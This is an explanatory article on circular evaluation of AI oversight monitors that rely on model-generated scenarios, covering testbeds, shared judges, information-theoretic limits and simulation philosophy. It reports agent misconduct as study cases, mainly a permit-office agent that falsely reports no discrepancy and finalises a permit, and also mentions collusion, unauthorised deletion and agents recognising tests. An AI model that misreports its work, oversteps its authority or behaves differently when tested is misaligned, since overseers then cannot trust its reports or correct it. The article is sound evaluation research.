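# Circularity in AI oversight evaluations that use generated scenarios

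## What is circular about testing AI oversight on generated scenarios?

An AI agent is a program built around a language model that can take actions for whoever runs it, such as searching records, editing files, sending messages or paying bills. It can also do damage while carrying out an ordinary task, so developers set up an oversight system, made up of software, human reviewers or both, to check its behaviour. The software is often a monitor, a program (frequently another language model) that reads the agent's activity and flags what looks harmful.

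Before anyone relies on a monitor in deployment (actual use rather than testing), someone has to measure its miss rate, the share of harmful cases it does not flag. This requires harmful cases, which are hard to obtain. Serious misconduct by agents is rare, companies keep their records private, and testers don't want to stage thefts with real bank accounts. Li, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *ATBench*, a collection of agent records for testing monitors, describe real records as expensive, sensitive or unsafe to collect at scale. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, treats simulation as essential for rare events but lists the mismatch between simulation and reality as a core limitation.

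A common solution is to have a language model write the cases. The scenario generator is the model, template or person that produces the test situations, including simulated users and the outputs of simulated tools. Its output is synthetic data, which comes from a model or program rather than a record of the world. The method is cheap and safe, and a tester can quickly generate a thousand cases of theft. But a monitor may do well either because it recognises misconduct or because it and the generator rest on the same assumptions about what misconduct looks like, and the score would be the same either way. A test is circular when its cases or labels rest on the same assumptions as the thing tested, so that passing cannot expose an error in them.

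### The loop

A testbed consists of the scenarios, the simulated environment, the agent, the monitor, the scoring rule and the judge (the model or person that labels what happened as harmful or safe). *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes one that runs almost without people. It measures agents and has no separate monitor, but it has all the other parts. Its scenarios are based on a taxonomy, a fixed list of 16 kinds of risk. For each kind, human experts wrote seven full scenarios to a set specification. GPT-5.4, a language model from OpenAI, expanded these into 100 candidates, and filtering kept 60. Across all 16 kinds, the generated and expert-written scenarios total 1,072.

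One scenario puts the agent in a building-permit office. According to a summary, every inspection has passed, but the underlying records show that a fire-safety reinspection is still pending. A simulated user with a deadline keeps pressing for the permit. In the run that Jia and colleagues publish, the agent looked up the records, reported that it had found no discrepancy and finalised the permit. The judge labelled the episode unsafe.

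GPT-5.4 also built the simulated tools, wrote the impatient user's messages and served as the main judge. If the taxonomy has no entry for agents that collude with each other, the generator writes no scenarios about collusion. A monitor added to read the same episodes would not look for collusion either if the developers took its instructions from the same taxonomy, and no case in the test would reveal the gap.

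Circularity can also enter through the agent's simulated environment. The generator's assumptions shape how simulated users apply pressure and how simulated tools report trouble. In the permit episode, the environment was able to log a forbidden tool call because the designers had put that tool on a list beforehand. A monitor that uses the same definition of a forbidden call can easily detect such calls.

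The judge in this testbed uses criteria from the scenario's own specification, so the same document determines both what happens and what counts as harm. If two agents colluded by accident in an episode, a judge using that document could well label the episode safe, and a monitor that stayed silent would get credit for a correct answer.

Jia and colleagues checked the judge, GPT-5.4, against people. Individual human labels agreed with the judge's in 78.1% of comparisons, close to the 80.0% rate at which two people labelling the same episode agreed with each other. However, the people also received a short statement of each scenario's safety boundary. Their agreement is evidence that the judge applied the boundary sensibly, but it doesn't show whether the boundary was in the right place.

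*HAICOSYSTEM* (Zhou, Kim and colleagues, 2024) also gives one model several roles. GPT-4o turned older test items into 111 of the 132 scenarios, then played the user, simulated the tools and graded the outcomes. The researchers repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash as user and grader and found the same overall trends. The results are therefore less likely to depend on a quirk of GPT-4o, although the two models could share a bias.

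Testers complete the loop when they use the results to adjust the monitor or write more scenarios. In *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), a script and a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked each part of a scenario, and the system rewrote whatever failed until it passed. The testers then ran the scenarios on three agents, one of them powered by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Human annotators read the results, and their complaints guided changes to the generator's prompts over three cycles. This surely improved the scenarios, but the annotators were judging whether each scenario worked as the designers intended. An external signal, meaning information about the world from outside the generator, would be something like a real incident or the result of running real code.

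Test designers can block part of this return path. *MOSAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of coding agents, uses separate phases to find cases, select them, check that an exploit works and score the results, so a reviewer's performance does not affect which cases are kept. Some of the models that helped build the test also took it. The paper reports no detectable advantage for them at its sample size, but does not claim to have ruled out circularity.

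### Model-written evaluations

The practice goes back largely to *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2023). The team, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, had language models generate 154 sets of test items about models' stated personality, politics and willingness to pursue dangerous goals. In the simplest sets, one model wrote statements that a certain kind of person would agree or disagree with. The team then used a preference model, which scores replies by how helpful human raters would find them, to select the statements with the highest-confidence labels. Crowdworkers checked samples from 133 of the sets and found 95.5% of the labels correct.

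The models that wrote, filtered and answered the questions were closely related. The writer was a dialogue model partway through training on human feedback, a method also used to train many of the models under test. The filter was the preference model that had guided the writer's training, and the researchers also tested preference models on the finished questions. Perez and colleagues acknowledged that biases in training data affect both the writer and the filter, that the writer did poorly on subjects it did not understand well, such as cryptography, and that the filter sometimes favoured textbook examples of a behaviour. When the researchers wanted statements that a follower of the philosopher Derek Parfit would reject, the writer often produced ones that almost anybody would reject, such as support for slavery.

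In 2024 other researchers re-examined the part of the collection that deals with advanced AI risks and found more obvious faults: duplicates, stray formatting codes, answer options with the word "CORRECT" attached, and two categories with the whole answer key inverted. The model Claude 3 Haiku gave the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions about seeking power and 88% of the model-written ones. Power-seeking was one of the categories with an inverted key, which may explain part of that gap. The human-written questions also had faults, and a newer model wrote better ones.

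Stronger models and careful proofreading can fix mistakes like these. Circularity is harder to fix because a crowdworker who reads a question can tell whether it is on topic and correctly labeled, but not which questions are missing from the set.

### Circular validation

Circularity can mean circular validation, in which the test and the tested system share assumptions, or circular learning, in which developers train the system on what they then test it on. The two often occur together, but circular validation can mislead even when the system was never trained on generated scenarios, as an invented example shows.

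Suppose a generator writes scenarios with two types of misconduct, A and B, but half of the misconduct in deployment is of another type, D, which nobody imagined.

| Type of misconduct | Share of generated scenarios | Share in deployment | Share the monitor catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 30% | 95% |
| B | 40% | 20% | 90% |
| D | 0% | 50% | 20% |

The monitor catches 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 90 = 93% on the generated scenarios and 0.3 × 95 + 0.2 × 90 + 0.5 × 20 = 56.5% in deployment. Its miss rate in deployment is 43.5%, about six times the 7% measured in the test.

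Generating more scenarios would not correct the 93%. The usual 95% margin of error for a proportion *p* measured on *n* cases is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). That gives about 1.6 percentage points either way with 1,000 scenarios and 0.16 with 100,000, but the result is still 36.5 points from the truth. The formula only covers random variation among the scenarios this generator would write, which do not include type D.

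The generator got the ratio of A to B right, at three to two, so all of the error comes from D. If D makes up half of real misconduct, the true catch rate could be anywhere from 46.5% to 96.5%, depending on how the monitor handles D. A circular score can therefore be too low as well as too high, because it contains no information about D.

The choice of test cases also affects the results of real monitor tests. Griffin, Makins and colleagues (2026) found in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* that one monitor's measured miss rate on the same tasks ranged from under 1% to 23%, depending on how they produced the test cases.

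Researchers have measured the effect of a shared judge directly in search engines. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) took search systems from a 2024 competition and re-sorted their results with Umbrela, a language-model judge that the competition had used to grade relevance. The re-sorting improved the results according to human graders. But when Umbrela also did the grading, twelve of the re-sorted systems scored above 0.95 out of 1, while the same twelve scored between 0.68 and 0.72 with human grades. Umbrela and the human graders also disagreed about which system was better in 18% of all pairs, more than twice the rate for the original systems.

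### Circular learning

When developers train a monitor on generated scenarios, the monitor takes on some of the generator's assumptions. This can happen even if no test case appears in the training data. *AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, describes a family of monitors trained on synthetic records of agents at work. The researchers generated more than 100,000 records from a taxonomy that sorts each risk by its source, how the agent fails and the resulting harm. They used the same taxonomy and generation method to produce a test of 500 cases. No tool in the test had appeared in training, and the best monitor reached 92.8% accuracy. That is decent evidence that it copes with unfamiliar tools, but the test could not include any kind of harm outside the taxonomy.

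A few months later Li and colleagues, an overlapping team, published a larger version of the test with longer records and harms that appear several steps after their cause. The monitor's accuracy fell to 64.0%. Circular learning may not explain the whole drop, because GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model, also fell, from 90.0% to 69.0%. But the specialised monitor fell further, from 2.8 points ahead of GPT-5.2 to 5 points behind it. This comparison is uncertain too, because GPT-5.2 was one of four models whose votes helped to set the labels in the earlier test, so its 90.0% may be partly circular too.

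However, a generator's assumptions can evidently be accurate enough for a monitor to learn something true from them. The *AgentDoG* monitor kept a lead of one to three points over GPT-5.2 on two benchmarks from other groups. When Li and colleagues trained a small model on 2,000 generated records, its accuracy rose from 81.0% to 87.6% on R-Judge, a benchmark that they describe as built from real agent records. Circular learning still undermines the score on the generator's own test, which would rise whether or not what the monitor learned was true.

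*StepGuard* (2026) presents a monitor that checks each of an agent's actions before the agent carries it out. The paper lists as a limitation that synthetic training data may inherit gaps, biases and labelling errors from the model that generated it and from the taxonomy. Zhou and colleagues advise against training on their scenarios at all, because an agent might learn to satisfy the grader without becoming safer.

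### Overfitting and leaked answers

Benchmark overfitting and data leaks are more familiar faults that also produce high test scores followed by disappointing performance in deployment. Overfitting happens when developers tune a system on a known set of cases until it learns the peculiarities of that set. A leak happens when test cases or their answers get into the training data. Dietz and colleagues list both separately from circularity, which they define as a feedback loop between the evaluator's assumptions and the system designers' choices.

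Testing the monitor on new scenarios from the same generator would help distinguish circularity from memorisation and overfitting. If the monitor had memorised leaked answers, its score would fall because the new cases have new answers. An overfitted monitor's score would fall for a similar reason, which is why *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* recommends hidden test sets and regular replacement of old ones. A circular score would not change much. In the example with types A, B and D, a second set of 100,000 scenarios would contain no case from the first, and the monitor would again score about 93%.

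## Can generated data say anything new about the world?

The strongest argument that generated data cannot contain anything new about the world comes from information theory. A generator can rewrite, recombine and embellish the data its makers gave it, but it receives no further information from the world while doing so. A thousand generated scenarios about theft therefore only rearrange what those data already contained about theft. The argument has a short proof, so anyone who disagrees has to reject one of its premises.

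The proof uses mutual information. The mutual information between X and Z, written I(X;Z), is how much learning Z reduces uncertainty about X, on average. It is measured in bits. One bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. If X and Z are unrelated, their mutual information is zero.

Let X be the answer to a yes-or-no question about the world, such as whether agents in deployment ever collude, and suppose both answers are equally likely at first. The developers have data D, perhaps a file of incident reports, that indicate the right answer nine times in ten. Reading the file cuts the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0.47, so I(X;D) is 0.53 bits. A scenario generator then reads the same file and produces output Z, a set of scenarios either with or without collusion. If it misreads the file one time in ten, its output matches the world 82% of the time, and I(X;Z) is 0.32 bits. A more careful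 generator would lose less information. Could any generator's output contain more than 0.53 bits about X?

### The data processing inequality

Suppose that X influences Z only through D. Somebody who already knows D then learns nothing more about X from Z. In symbols, I(X;Z|D) = 0, where the bar means "given". The data processing inequality states that under this condition

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;D).

To prove it, start from the information that D and Z together give about X. The total is the same whichever of them one reads first, so there are two ways to write it:

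I(X;D,Z) = I(X;D) + I(X;Z|D)

I(X;D,Z) = I(X;Z) + I(X;D|Z)

The last term of the first line is zero by assumption. Setting the two lines equal gives

I(X;Z) = I(X;D) − I(X;D|Z),

and since mutual information is never negative, I(X;Z) cannot be larger than I(X;D).

The two are equal only if I(X;D|Z) is zero, which means that Z preserves all of D's information about X. Xie's lecture slides for a course at Duke University sum up the theorem as "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference." Noisy processing loses some information. A stronger inequality in *Information measures*, lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, implies that a generator that flips a yes-or-no input one time in ten can pass on at most 64% of the input's information about X. In the collusion example, that limit is 0.34 bits, slightly above the 0.32 bits that got through.

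The proof applies to any generator, from a hundred-line script to the largest language model, as long as the generator's output depends on the world only through D.

### Closed and open loops

Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply the inequality to models that learn from their own output. A model in state Z₁ generates synthetic data, and training on those data produces the next state, Z₂. The world influences Z₂ only through Z₁, so I(X;Z₂) is at most I(X;Z₁), and the same holds for every later round. Such a loop, which they call information-closed, can at best preserve the information it starts with. In practice, each round draws a limited sample and trains imperfectly, so some information is usually lost. They use this loss to explain model collapse and drift in judges' standards.

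A testbed can form a closed loop even if nobody retrains a model. If developers revise the generator's prompts using only its scenarios and a judge based on the same assumptions, after fifty rounds they know no more about which harms occur in deployment than they did at the start.

Random sampling does not raise the ceiling. The random choices, R, have no connection with the world, so D and R together contain exactly as much information about X as D alone. Sampling does add variety, including scenarios nobody asked for. Among 10,000 loosely sampled scenarios, there may well be one showing a kind of misconduct that really happens and that the developers never imagined. But there may also be hundreds showing kinds that never happen, and nothing inside the loop distinguishes the real kind from the others.

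Variety becomes useful once an external signal can do the picking. A tester of coding agents can generate a thousand attacks, run each one against real software and keep those that work. Writing S for the signal, Li, Sun and Deng replace D in the inequality with the pair D and S, and obtain

I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;D) + I(X;S|D).

The last term is the information S provides about the world beyond what D already contained. If it is above zero, the loop is information-open. Suppose S is a second file of incident reports, also right nine times in ten, whose errors are unrelated to those in the first. Each file alone provides 0.53 bits and the two together provide 0.74, so S adds 0.21. A photocopy of the first file would add nothing. The bound is only the most that developers could gain, and they gain nothing from the new file if they don't read it.

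Li, Sun and Deng count program tests and real environments as external signals, along with rubrics and judges that the developers hold constant. A fixed judge cannot drift along with the model, which is their main concern. But in a testbed, if the developers wrote the judge's instructions from the same taxonomy as the scenarios, and the judge has no other source of information, then I(X;S|D) is zero however stable the judge is. Li, Sun and Deng also list nuanced safety judgments among the areas where reliable verification is hard, so that loops either stay closed or depend on noisier references. Much of what a monitor has to decide about an agent requires such judgments.

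### Ten thousand synthetic observations

Statisticians reach the same limit with a different measure. Fisher information describes how precisely an unknown quantity, such as an average, can be estimated from a sample. It is high if a small change in the quantity would make the observed data much more or less probable. No unbiased estimate can have a variance below 1 divided by the Fisher information. For the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, each independent observation contributes 1 unit, so a hundred observations allow a standard error as low as 0.1.

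Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi (2026), in *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge*, prove that a synthetic sample adds no Fisher information to the real sample behind it. Write θ for the unknown quantity. The log-probability of both samples splits into two parts:

log p(real, synthetic; θ) = log p(real; θ) + log p(synthetic | real).

The second part does not contain θ, because the generator had access to the real sample but not to θ. Fisher information depends on how the log-probability changes with θ, so the second part drops out. Someone who receives only the synthetic sample therefore has at most as much information about θ as the original sample contains.

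Much can go wrong, for example, when an analyst uses 100 real observations to estimate the unknown mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, then draws 10,000 synthetic observations from the fitted distribution.

| Data used to estimate the mean | Fisher information | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 real observations | 100 | ±0.196 |
| 10,000 synthetic observations, treated as synthetic | 99 | ±0.197 |
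| Both together | 100 | ±0.196 |
| 10,000 synthetic observations, treated as real | 10,000 (wrongly) | ±0.0196 |

The average of the synthetic observations is very close to the fitted mean, but the fitted mean typically differs from the true mean by about 0.1, and drawing more observations from the fit does not reduce that error. The naive 95% interval of about ±0.02 therefore contains the true mean only about 15% of the time. The best option is to discard the 10,000 synthetic observations and use the original hundred.

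An analyst who has only the synthetic sample can correct the naive standard error. In *The Real Deal Behind the Artificial Appeal*, Decruyenaere, Dehaene and colleagues (2023) prove that it has to grow by a factor of √(1 + *m*/*n*), where *m* is the number of synthetic observations and *n* the number of real ones. Here the factor is √101, or about 10. They regard this as a minimum. In their simulations, the correction was not enough for data from deep generative models (neural networks that learn to imitate a dataset), and analysts who relied on it would still have reported too many effects that did not exist.

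Generating more scenarios can shrink the calculated margin of error without adding information about real incidents. Suppose a developer has 100 real incidents, 30 of them thefts, and builds a generator that reproduces those proportions. About 3,000 of 10,000 generated scenarios will be thefts, and the usual formula gives a margin of error of 0.9 percentage points on the 30%. But the 30% comes from only 100 real incidents, so its margin of error is still 9 points.

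### What augmentation adds

Yet making extra data out of existing data often improves a model, and has done for decades. The usual method is augmentation, in which developers alter examples in ways that they assume do not change the label. Dale and colleagues give the example of an image classifier trained on photographs and rotated copies of them. The copies show no new scenery, but they encode the developers' belief that sky is still sky when the picture is upside down, which the classifier could not have learned from upright photographs. In terms of the inequality, this belief is an external signal, and augmentation is a convenient way to add it to a model that cannot take it in any other way.

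So the benefit depends on whether the belief is true. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, prove that if a set of alterations leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, averaging over them reduces the variance of an estimate. If the distribution changes slightly, averaging still reduces variance but also introduces bias, and the result can be worse than no augmentation. *Gaussian and Non-Gaussian Universality of Data Augmentation* (2022) shows that outside their setting, augmentation increases the variance of some estimators.

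The obvious assumption to build into generated data for a monitor is that paraphrasing a text does not change how harmful it is. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) examined six guard models, which are classifiers that score a language model's answers for safety. One of them gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41, which counts as unsafe. Pinneri and Louizos had a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, write sets of paraphrases, and trained each guard model to give every sentence in a set the same score. They used no new human labels, but on a separate human-labeled benchmark the larger LLaMA Guard model's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 74.5%, and four of the other five models also improved.

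This real gain from generated text came from a true belief about language, but such a belief can easily mislead. When Pinneri and Louizos used the average score of each set as the common target, the guard models became very consistent, but partly by drifting towards calling everything safe, and their accuracy fell. The improvement came only with a more cautious target. In unfamiliar styles such as legalese and pirate talk, the trained LLaMA Guard model reversed its confident "unsafe" judgements less often, but its confident "safe" judgements more often (10.0% of them, up from 6.5%).

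The researchers also used Qwen 1.5 4B to judge which paraphrases had kept their meaning. When they checked it on a standard test of sentence similarity, more than 90% of the pairs it accepted as equivalent were close in meaning. But similar sentences can still differ in a way that a monitor needs to detect. "I deleted the backups, as you asked" and "I deleted the backups" are close in meaning, but only in the first does the agent claim to have had permission. A monitor trained to treat them alike would learn to ignore whether an action was authorised.

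Generated data can also help by reducing the variance of an estimate. Huang, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models*, trained a generator on 0.1 nanoseconds of simulated molecular motion. Estimates from its synthetic output were about as accurate as those from 0.25 to 0.5 nanoseconds of the original, computationally demanding simulation. The generator smoothed out random variation in its small training sample, which added a little bias but greatly reduced variance. This does not contradict the Fisher-information bound, which limits unbiased estimates. Drawing more synthetic data reduced the error until it levelled off at a floor set by the generator's bias and the small size of its training sample.

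Smoothing suits molecular motion, where chance irregularities in the sample are noise, but its value is doubtful for rare misconduct. If 1 incident in 100 is of an unusual kind, a generator that smooths the sample may treat that incident as noise too, even though it may be the most informative one. *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (2026) argues that augmented data can be more or less faithful to the truth than the original data, depending on the original sample and the assumptions made. Its example is synthetic résumés that Amazon might create to correct a hiring algorithm's bias against women. Whoever writes them has to decide what the missing women's résumés would have looked like.

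### New to whom?

The proof assumed that the world affects the generator's output only through D. If D is a file that the developers put together, this assumption is false for a large language model, which was also trained on much of what people have written. If W is its training text, the ceiling rises from I(X;D) to I(X;D,W). For example, a software engineer who builds a testbed for an accounting agent may never have heard of invoice splitting, in which someone breaks a large payment into parts that are each below the approval limit. The model's training text probably includes many accounts of it. A scenario about invoice splitting would teach the engineer something new and true about the world, although the information was already in the generator's training text.

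Dale and colleagues discuss the same situation in medicine. A hospital asks a central repository for synthetic patient records, built from the real records of many hospitals. The hospital can learn from these because they are based on real patients it has never seen. But some of its own patients may be in the repository too, and it would then count them twice. The hospital needs to know how many real records went into the synthetic ones and how far they overlap with its own. An evaluator can't find this out for scenarios generated by a language model, and so can't tell whether one about invoice splitting is based on a thousand court cases or one novel.

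Researchers can estimate how much a model knows when they have real data for comparison. In *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, Huang, Wu and Wang (2025) had eight models answer survey questions as invented people, and compared the results with real answers to 385 questions about public opinion and 412 school mathematics questions. They found the largest number of simulated answers that could be used before the resulting interval missed the real average too often, and converted it into an equivalent number of real respondents. GPT-4o did best on the opinion questions, where its answers were equivalent to those of about 58 people. For pupils' answers to the mathematics questions, every model was equivalent to about 20 people or fewer.

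So these models, most of them now old, did contain some information that an evaluator without survey data would lack, but not much. Fifty-eight respondents give a margin of error of about 13 percentage points on an evenly split yes-or-no question, and 20 give about 22. Asking the model for another thousand answers only narrows the interval around the model's own average answer. Oversight evaluations have a further problem. Huang, Wu and Wang could calculate the figure of 58 only because real people had already answered similar questions, and there is hardly any such record for misconduct by AI agents.

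The lack of a record also limits what W can contain. Courts and newspapers have documented human fraud for centuries, but fraud by AI agents is recent, much of the evidence is in companies' private logs, and next year's agents will fail in some ways that have not happened yet. To write scenarios about such failures, a language model has to extrapolate from human misconduct, science fiction and research papers about AI risk. The extrapolation will sometimes be right, but an evaluator reading the scenario needs an external signal to tell whether it is extrapolated or based on recorded cases.

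The monitor's response to the test is new information for both the evaluator and the generator. The monitor is a real program, and its verdict on a scenario is a fact about the world that no one could learn from the developers' file. But verdicts on the kinds of misconduct in the test cannot reveal that another kind is missing, as in the invented example with types A, B and D.

The inequality also assumes that the reader of the data already knows everything that follows from D, as an observer with unlimited computing power would. But *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) argues that computation can give a real observer usable information that was previously out of reach.

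## What can a simulation reveal that its makers did not know?

People who build a simulator know its rules but rarely all the consequences of those rules, and running the simulator can reveal some of them. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess from the rules alone by playing against itself, and became stronger than any human player. Everything it learned about openings and tactics followed from the rules and the training procedure. An observer with unlimited computing power could have worked it out in advance, but the results were still new to people. The data processing inequality does not rule this out, because it does not account for how hard something is to work out.

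A testbed for AI agents also produces results its designers did not foresee. In the permit-office scenario described earlier, they did not write the agent's decision to finalise the permit. Philosophers of science disagree about whether such a result is more like the conclusion of an argument or the outcome of an experiment.

### Inference and discovery

Beisbart and Norton (2012), in *Why Monte Carlo Simulations Are Inferences and Not Experiments*, distinguish discovery from inference. Discovery requires contact with the thing studied, as when Henry Cavendish measured the gravitational attraction between lead masses in 1798. Inference only transforms knowledge that somebody already has. They argue that simulation is always inference. For example, a physicist can predict a pendulum's motion by solving an approximate version of its equation of motion with pencil and paper, or by having a computer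 calculate its position a fraction of a second at a time. Both methods derive their results from the same equation, but the computer takes many more steps.

Monte Carlo simulations look more like experiments because they use random numbers, which nobody can predict. Beisbart and Norton estimate π/4, about 0.7854, by averaging a function at random points. One series gave 0.816 with 100 points, 0.796 with 1,000 and 0.785 with 10,000. Their random numbers came from a formula. A roulette wheel would have worked just as well, but they would have learned nothing about the wheel, because the method only needs numbers whose distribution is already known.

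Beisbart (2012), in *How can computer simulations produce new knowledge?*, argues that a conclusion can be new even if the premises already imply it, because people do not automatically know everything that follows from what they know. But the conclusion is only as reliable as the premises. If the designers are wrong about how permit offices work, a flawless simulation of their assumptions may well mislead them.

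Parker (2020), in *Evidence and Knowledge from Computer Simulation*, describes simulation results as higher-order evidence, meaning evidence that somebody has collected other evidence on the question. For example, a forecast of rain indicates that somebody has pressure readings that point to rain. A person who hasn't seen those readings can therefore learn something new from the forecast, while the meteorologist who took them may learn much less.

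*Why computer simulations are not inferences* grants that simulations respect the logic of valid arguments but denies that people learn from them as they do from arguments. It proposes calling them "surrogate experiments", meaning experiments that researchers knowingly carry out on the wrong kind of system. Part of the disagreement is about where a simulation begins and ends. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* defines simulation broadly, to include choosing the model and justifying the conclusions drawn from it. Observation can enter at both stages, even if the run itself is pure calculation. Whether or not simulations are inferences, a tester of AI agents needs to know how well the simulator stands in for the real thing.

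### Surprise and confoundment

Morgan (2005), in *Experiments versus models*, compares mathematical models in economics with laboratory experiments on people. Both can surprise researchers, but only experiments can also confound them, by producing results that existing theory cannot explain. Economists can in principle trace any result of a model, however unexpected, back to something that went into it.

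One of Morgan's examples is preference reversal, in which people choose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected. Economists first suspected a fault in the experiments and tried other designs, but the pattern kept appearing and they eventually accepted it as a real feature of behaviour. They could discover it only because the participants were free to do something the experimenters did not expect. Morgan attributes this difference between experiments and models to their materials, since an experiment contains real people making decisions and a model contains mathematics.

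A test with generated scenarios places a real agent among simulated users and tools. The agent can do things that nobody built into the test, but the users and tools are models, so an odd reply from a simulated bank is evidence about the generator rather than about banks. Testers therefore have to work out where a surprise came from. Suppose a simulated bank reports that a payment has failed, although its ledger shows the money leaving, and the agent pays again. The second payment may show that the agent is careless, or only that the generator produced inconsistent records.

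Some philosophers reply that sharing a material with the real system matters less than this contrast implies. A computer is also a physical system, and conclusions about the world depend on similarity in the respects that matter to the question. A laboratory chamber of air contains the same material as the atmosphere, but a computer model forecasts the weather better. The reply is also a reason not to trust a test too much just because it uses the real agent. The agent may behave differently once deployed, even with the same weights, for instance if it recognised the test as a test.

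### Epiplexity

Finzi and colleagues propose a way to measure what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. Suppose somebody wants to compress a dataset X in two parts: a program P that captures its patterns, and then whatever details the program fails to predict. Among all programs that run within a time limit T, take the one with the smallest total length

|P| + E[log₂(1/P(X))].

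Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the second term is the average number of bits needed to specify the data given the program. The length of the best program is the *epiplexity* of the data, S_T(X), which measures the structure that the observer can learn. The remaining bits are the *time-bounded entropy*, H_T(X), which measures what still looks random to the observer.

A long record of coin tosses has almost no epiplexity because no program can predict it better than by guessing. The sequence 010101… has almost none either, because a very short program predicts all of it. High epiplexity requires patterns that take a long program to describe. To estimate epiplexity roughly, Finzi and colleagues train a neural network on the data and add up how far its error at each step exceeds its final error. The total is large if the network keeps learning for a long time.

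Deterministic computation can increase both quantities. A pseudorandom generator might expand a secret 128-bit seed into a million bits that no efficient program can distinguish from coin tosses. The output contains at most 128 bits of information by the ordinary measure, because the seed determines it completely. But an observer who cannot try all 2¹²⁸ seeds faces almost a million unpredictable bits. The computation has added a lot of time-bounded entropy but hardly any epiplexity.

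Finzi and colleagues used cellular automata to show epiplexity growing. A cellular automaton is a row of cells, each either on or off, with a fixed rule that sets each cell's next state from its present state and those of its two neighbours. The researchers applied three such rules 48 times to random rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the last row from the first.

| Rule | What happened in training | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
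|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The model quickly learned to predict the result | Low | Low |
| 30 | The model made no progress | Low | High |
| 54 | The model kept improving slowly | High | Medium |

The three programs are about equally short and need about the same amount of computation to run. Rule 54 differs because it produces small patterns that travel along the row and collide. A model that cannot calculate all 48 steps has to learn how these patterns behave, which takes a much longer description than the rule itself. In another experiment, a model could work through the intermediate steps. With enough computing power it suddenly did better, probably because it had learned the simple rule, and the measured epiplexity fell. The same data therefore contain different amounts of learnable structure for different observers.

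None of this breaks the data processing inequality, which concerns information about some fact in the world. The definition of epiplexity does not refer to any such fact. Suppose a programmer invents a bank with intricate rules and simulates a million transactions. The records could have very high epiplexity, and a model trained on them could learn a lot about the invented bank, but the records would contain no more information about real banks than the programmer had put in.

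Structure learned from one set of data can still be useful for other tasks. Finzi and colleagues trained models on the same chess games in two formats, one with the moves followed by the final position and the other with the final position first. The two formats contain the same information, but the second is harder to predict and had higher epiplexity. Models trained on the second format solved chess puzzles about as well as models trained on the first, and were clearly better at judging which side was ahead. The researchers warn that high epiplexity does not guarantee an advantage on any particular task. Chess is also a favourable case because the same rules govern the training games and the later tasks, and nobody has a comparable set of rules for misconduct by AI agents.

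### Where self-play stalls

If computation can create learnable structure, a generator and a learner might improve each other indefinitely. *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three kinds of programming task: predicting a program's output, finding an input that produces a given output, and writing a program that fits given inputs and outputs. In this kind of self-play, a proposer writes tasks, a solver attempts them and a verifier provides feedback. One language model can play all three roles.

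The researchers first compared proposers and solvers without running the loop. Stronger proposers wrote tasks with more epiplexity, and the program-writing tasks had much more than the other two kinds. As the solvers got larger, the measured epiplexity rose and then fell. Liu and colleagues think the largest solvers memorised the data instead of learning its structure.

Liu and colleagues then ran the loop for many rounds. Epiplexity fluctuated wildly when it should have risen steadily, the solver got worse, and the proposer's tasks became far less varied. The earlier researchers whose set-up they followed had reported that the proposer drifted towards trivial tasks, such as a program that returns its input unchanged.

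The set-up checked answers by running code, which gave the loop an external signal. But this only showed whether an answer was correct, and a correct answer to a trivial task is easy to produce. Liu and colleagues argue that such loops need new material from outside, chosen to suit what the model can currently learn. They also argue for increasing the model's capacity as the data become richer, and for updating the proposer and verifier as the solver improves. Their experiments were small and meant as illustrations, and they acknowledge that epiplexity is a new measure that few people have validated. It can also rise because of structure that is useless for the task.

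A testbed could stall in a similar way if developers reward a scenario generator for each scenario that a monitor gets wrong. The generator might settle on one strange kind of scenario that reliably confuses the monitor, whether or not anything like it happens in deployment.

### Existence proofs, conditional claims and rates

A finding from a testbed can be stated as three kinds of claim, which differ greatly in how much they depend on the generator. An existence proof shows that the agent can fail in a particular way. A conditional claim is that the agent will fail, or will fail with a certain probability, if deployment resembles the test in certain respects. A rate is the share of deployment cases in which the agent fails.

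Suppose an agent in a permit office wrongly approves 40% of applications when the records conflict and the user has a deadline, and 2% of all others. The generator likes drama, so half of its scenarios have conflicting records and a deadline. In the real office only one application in twenty does. If *P*(*c*) is the share of situations of type *c*, and *f*(*c*) is how often the agent fails in them, the overall rate is

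Σ *P*(*c*) *f*(*c*).

The test gives a failure rate of 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 2% = 21%, but the true rate is 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 2% = 3.9%. The generator's wrong proportions make the overall rate more than five times too high, but they do not affect the 40% and the 2%, which are conditional claims. The existence proof needs only one genuine failure.

A generator can also be wrong about how the environment behaves. For example, the simulated permit software might let an agent issue a permit while an inspection is pending, when the real software would block it. If the agent tries to issue the permit, the test still shows that it can make that mistake, but not that the real software would allow it.

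| Claim | If the generator gets the proportions wrong | If the generator gets the environment wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Existence proof | Survives | Survives for what the agent tried to do, but not for the damage |
| Conditional claim | Survives | Survives only if the error makes no difference to the outcome |
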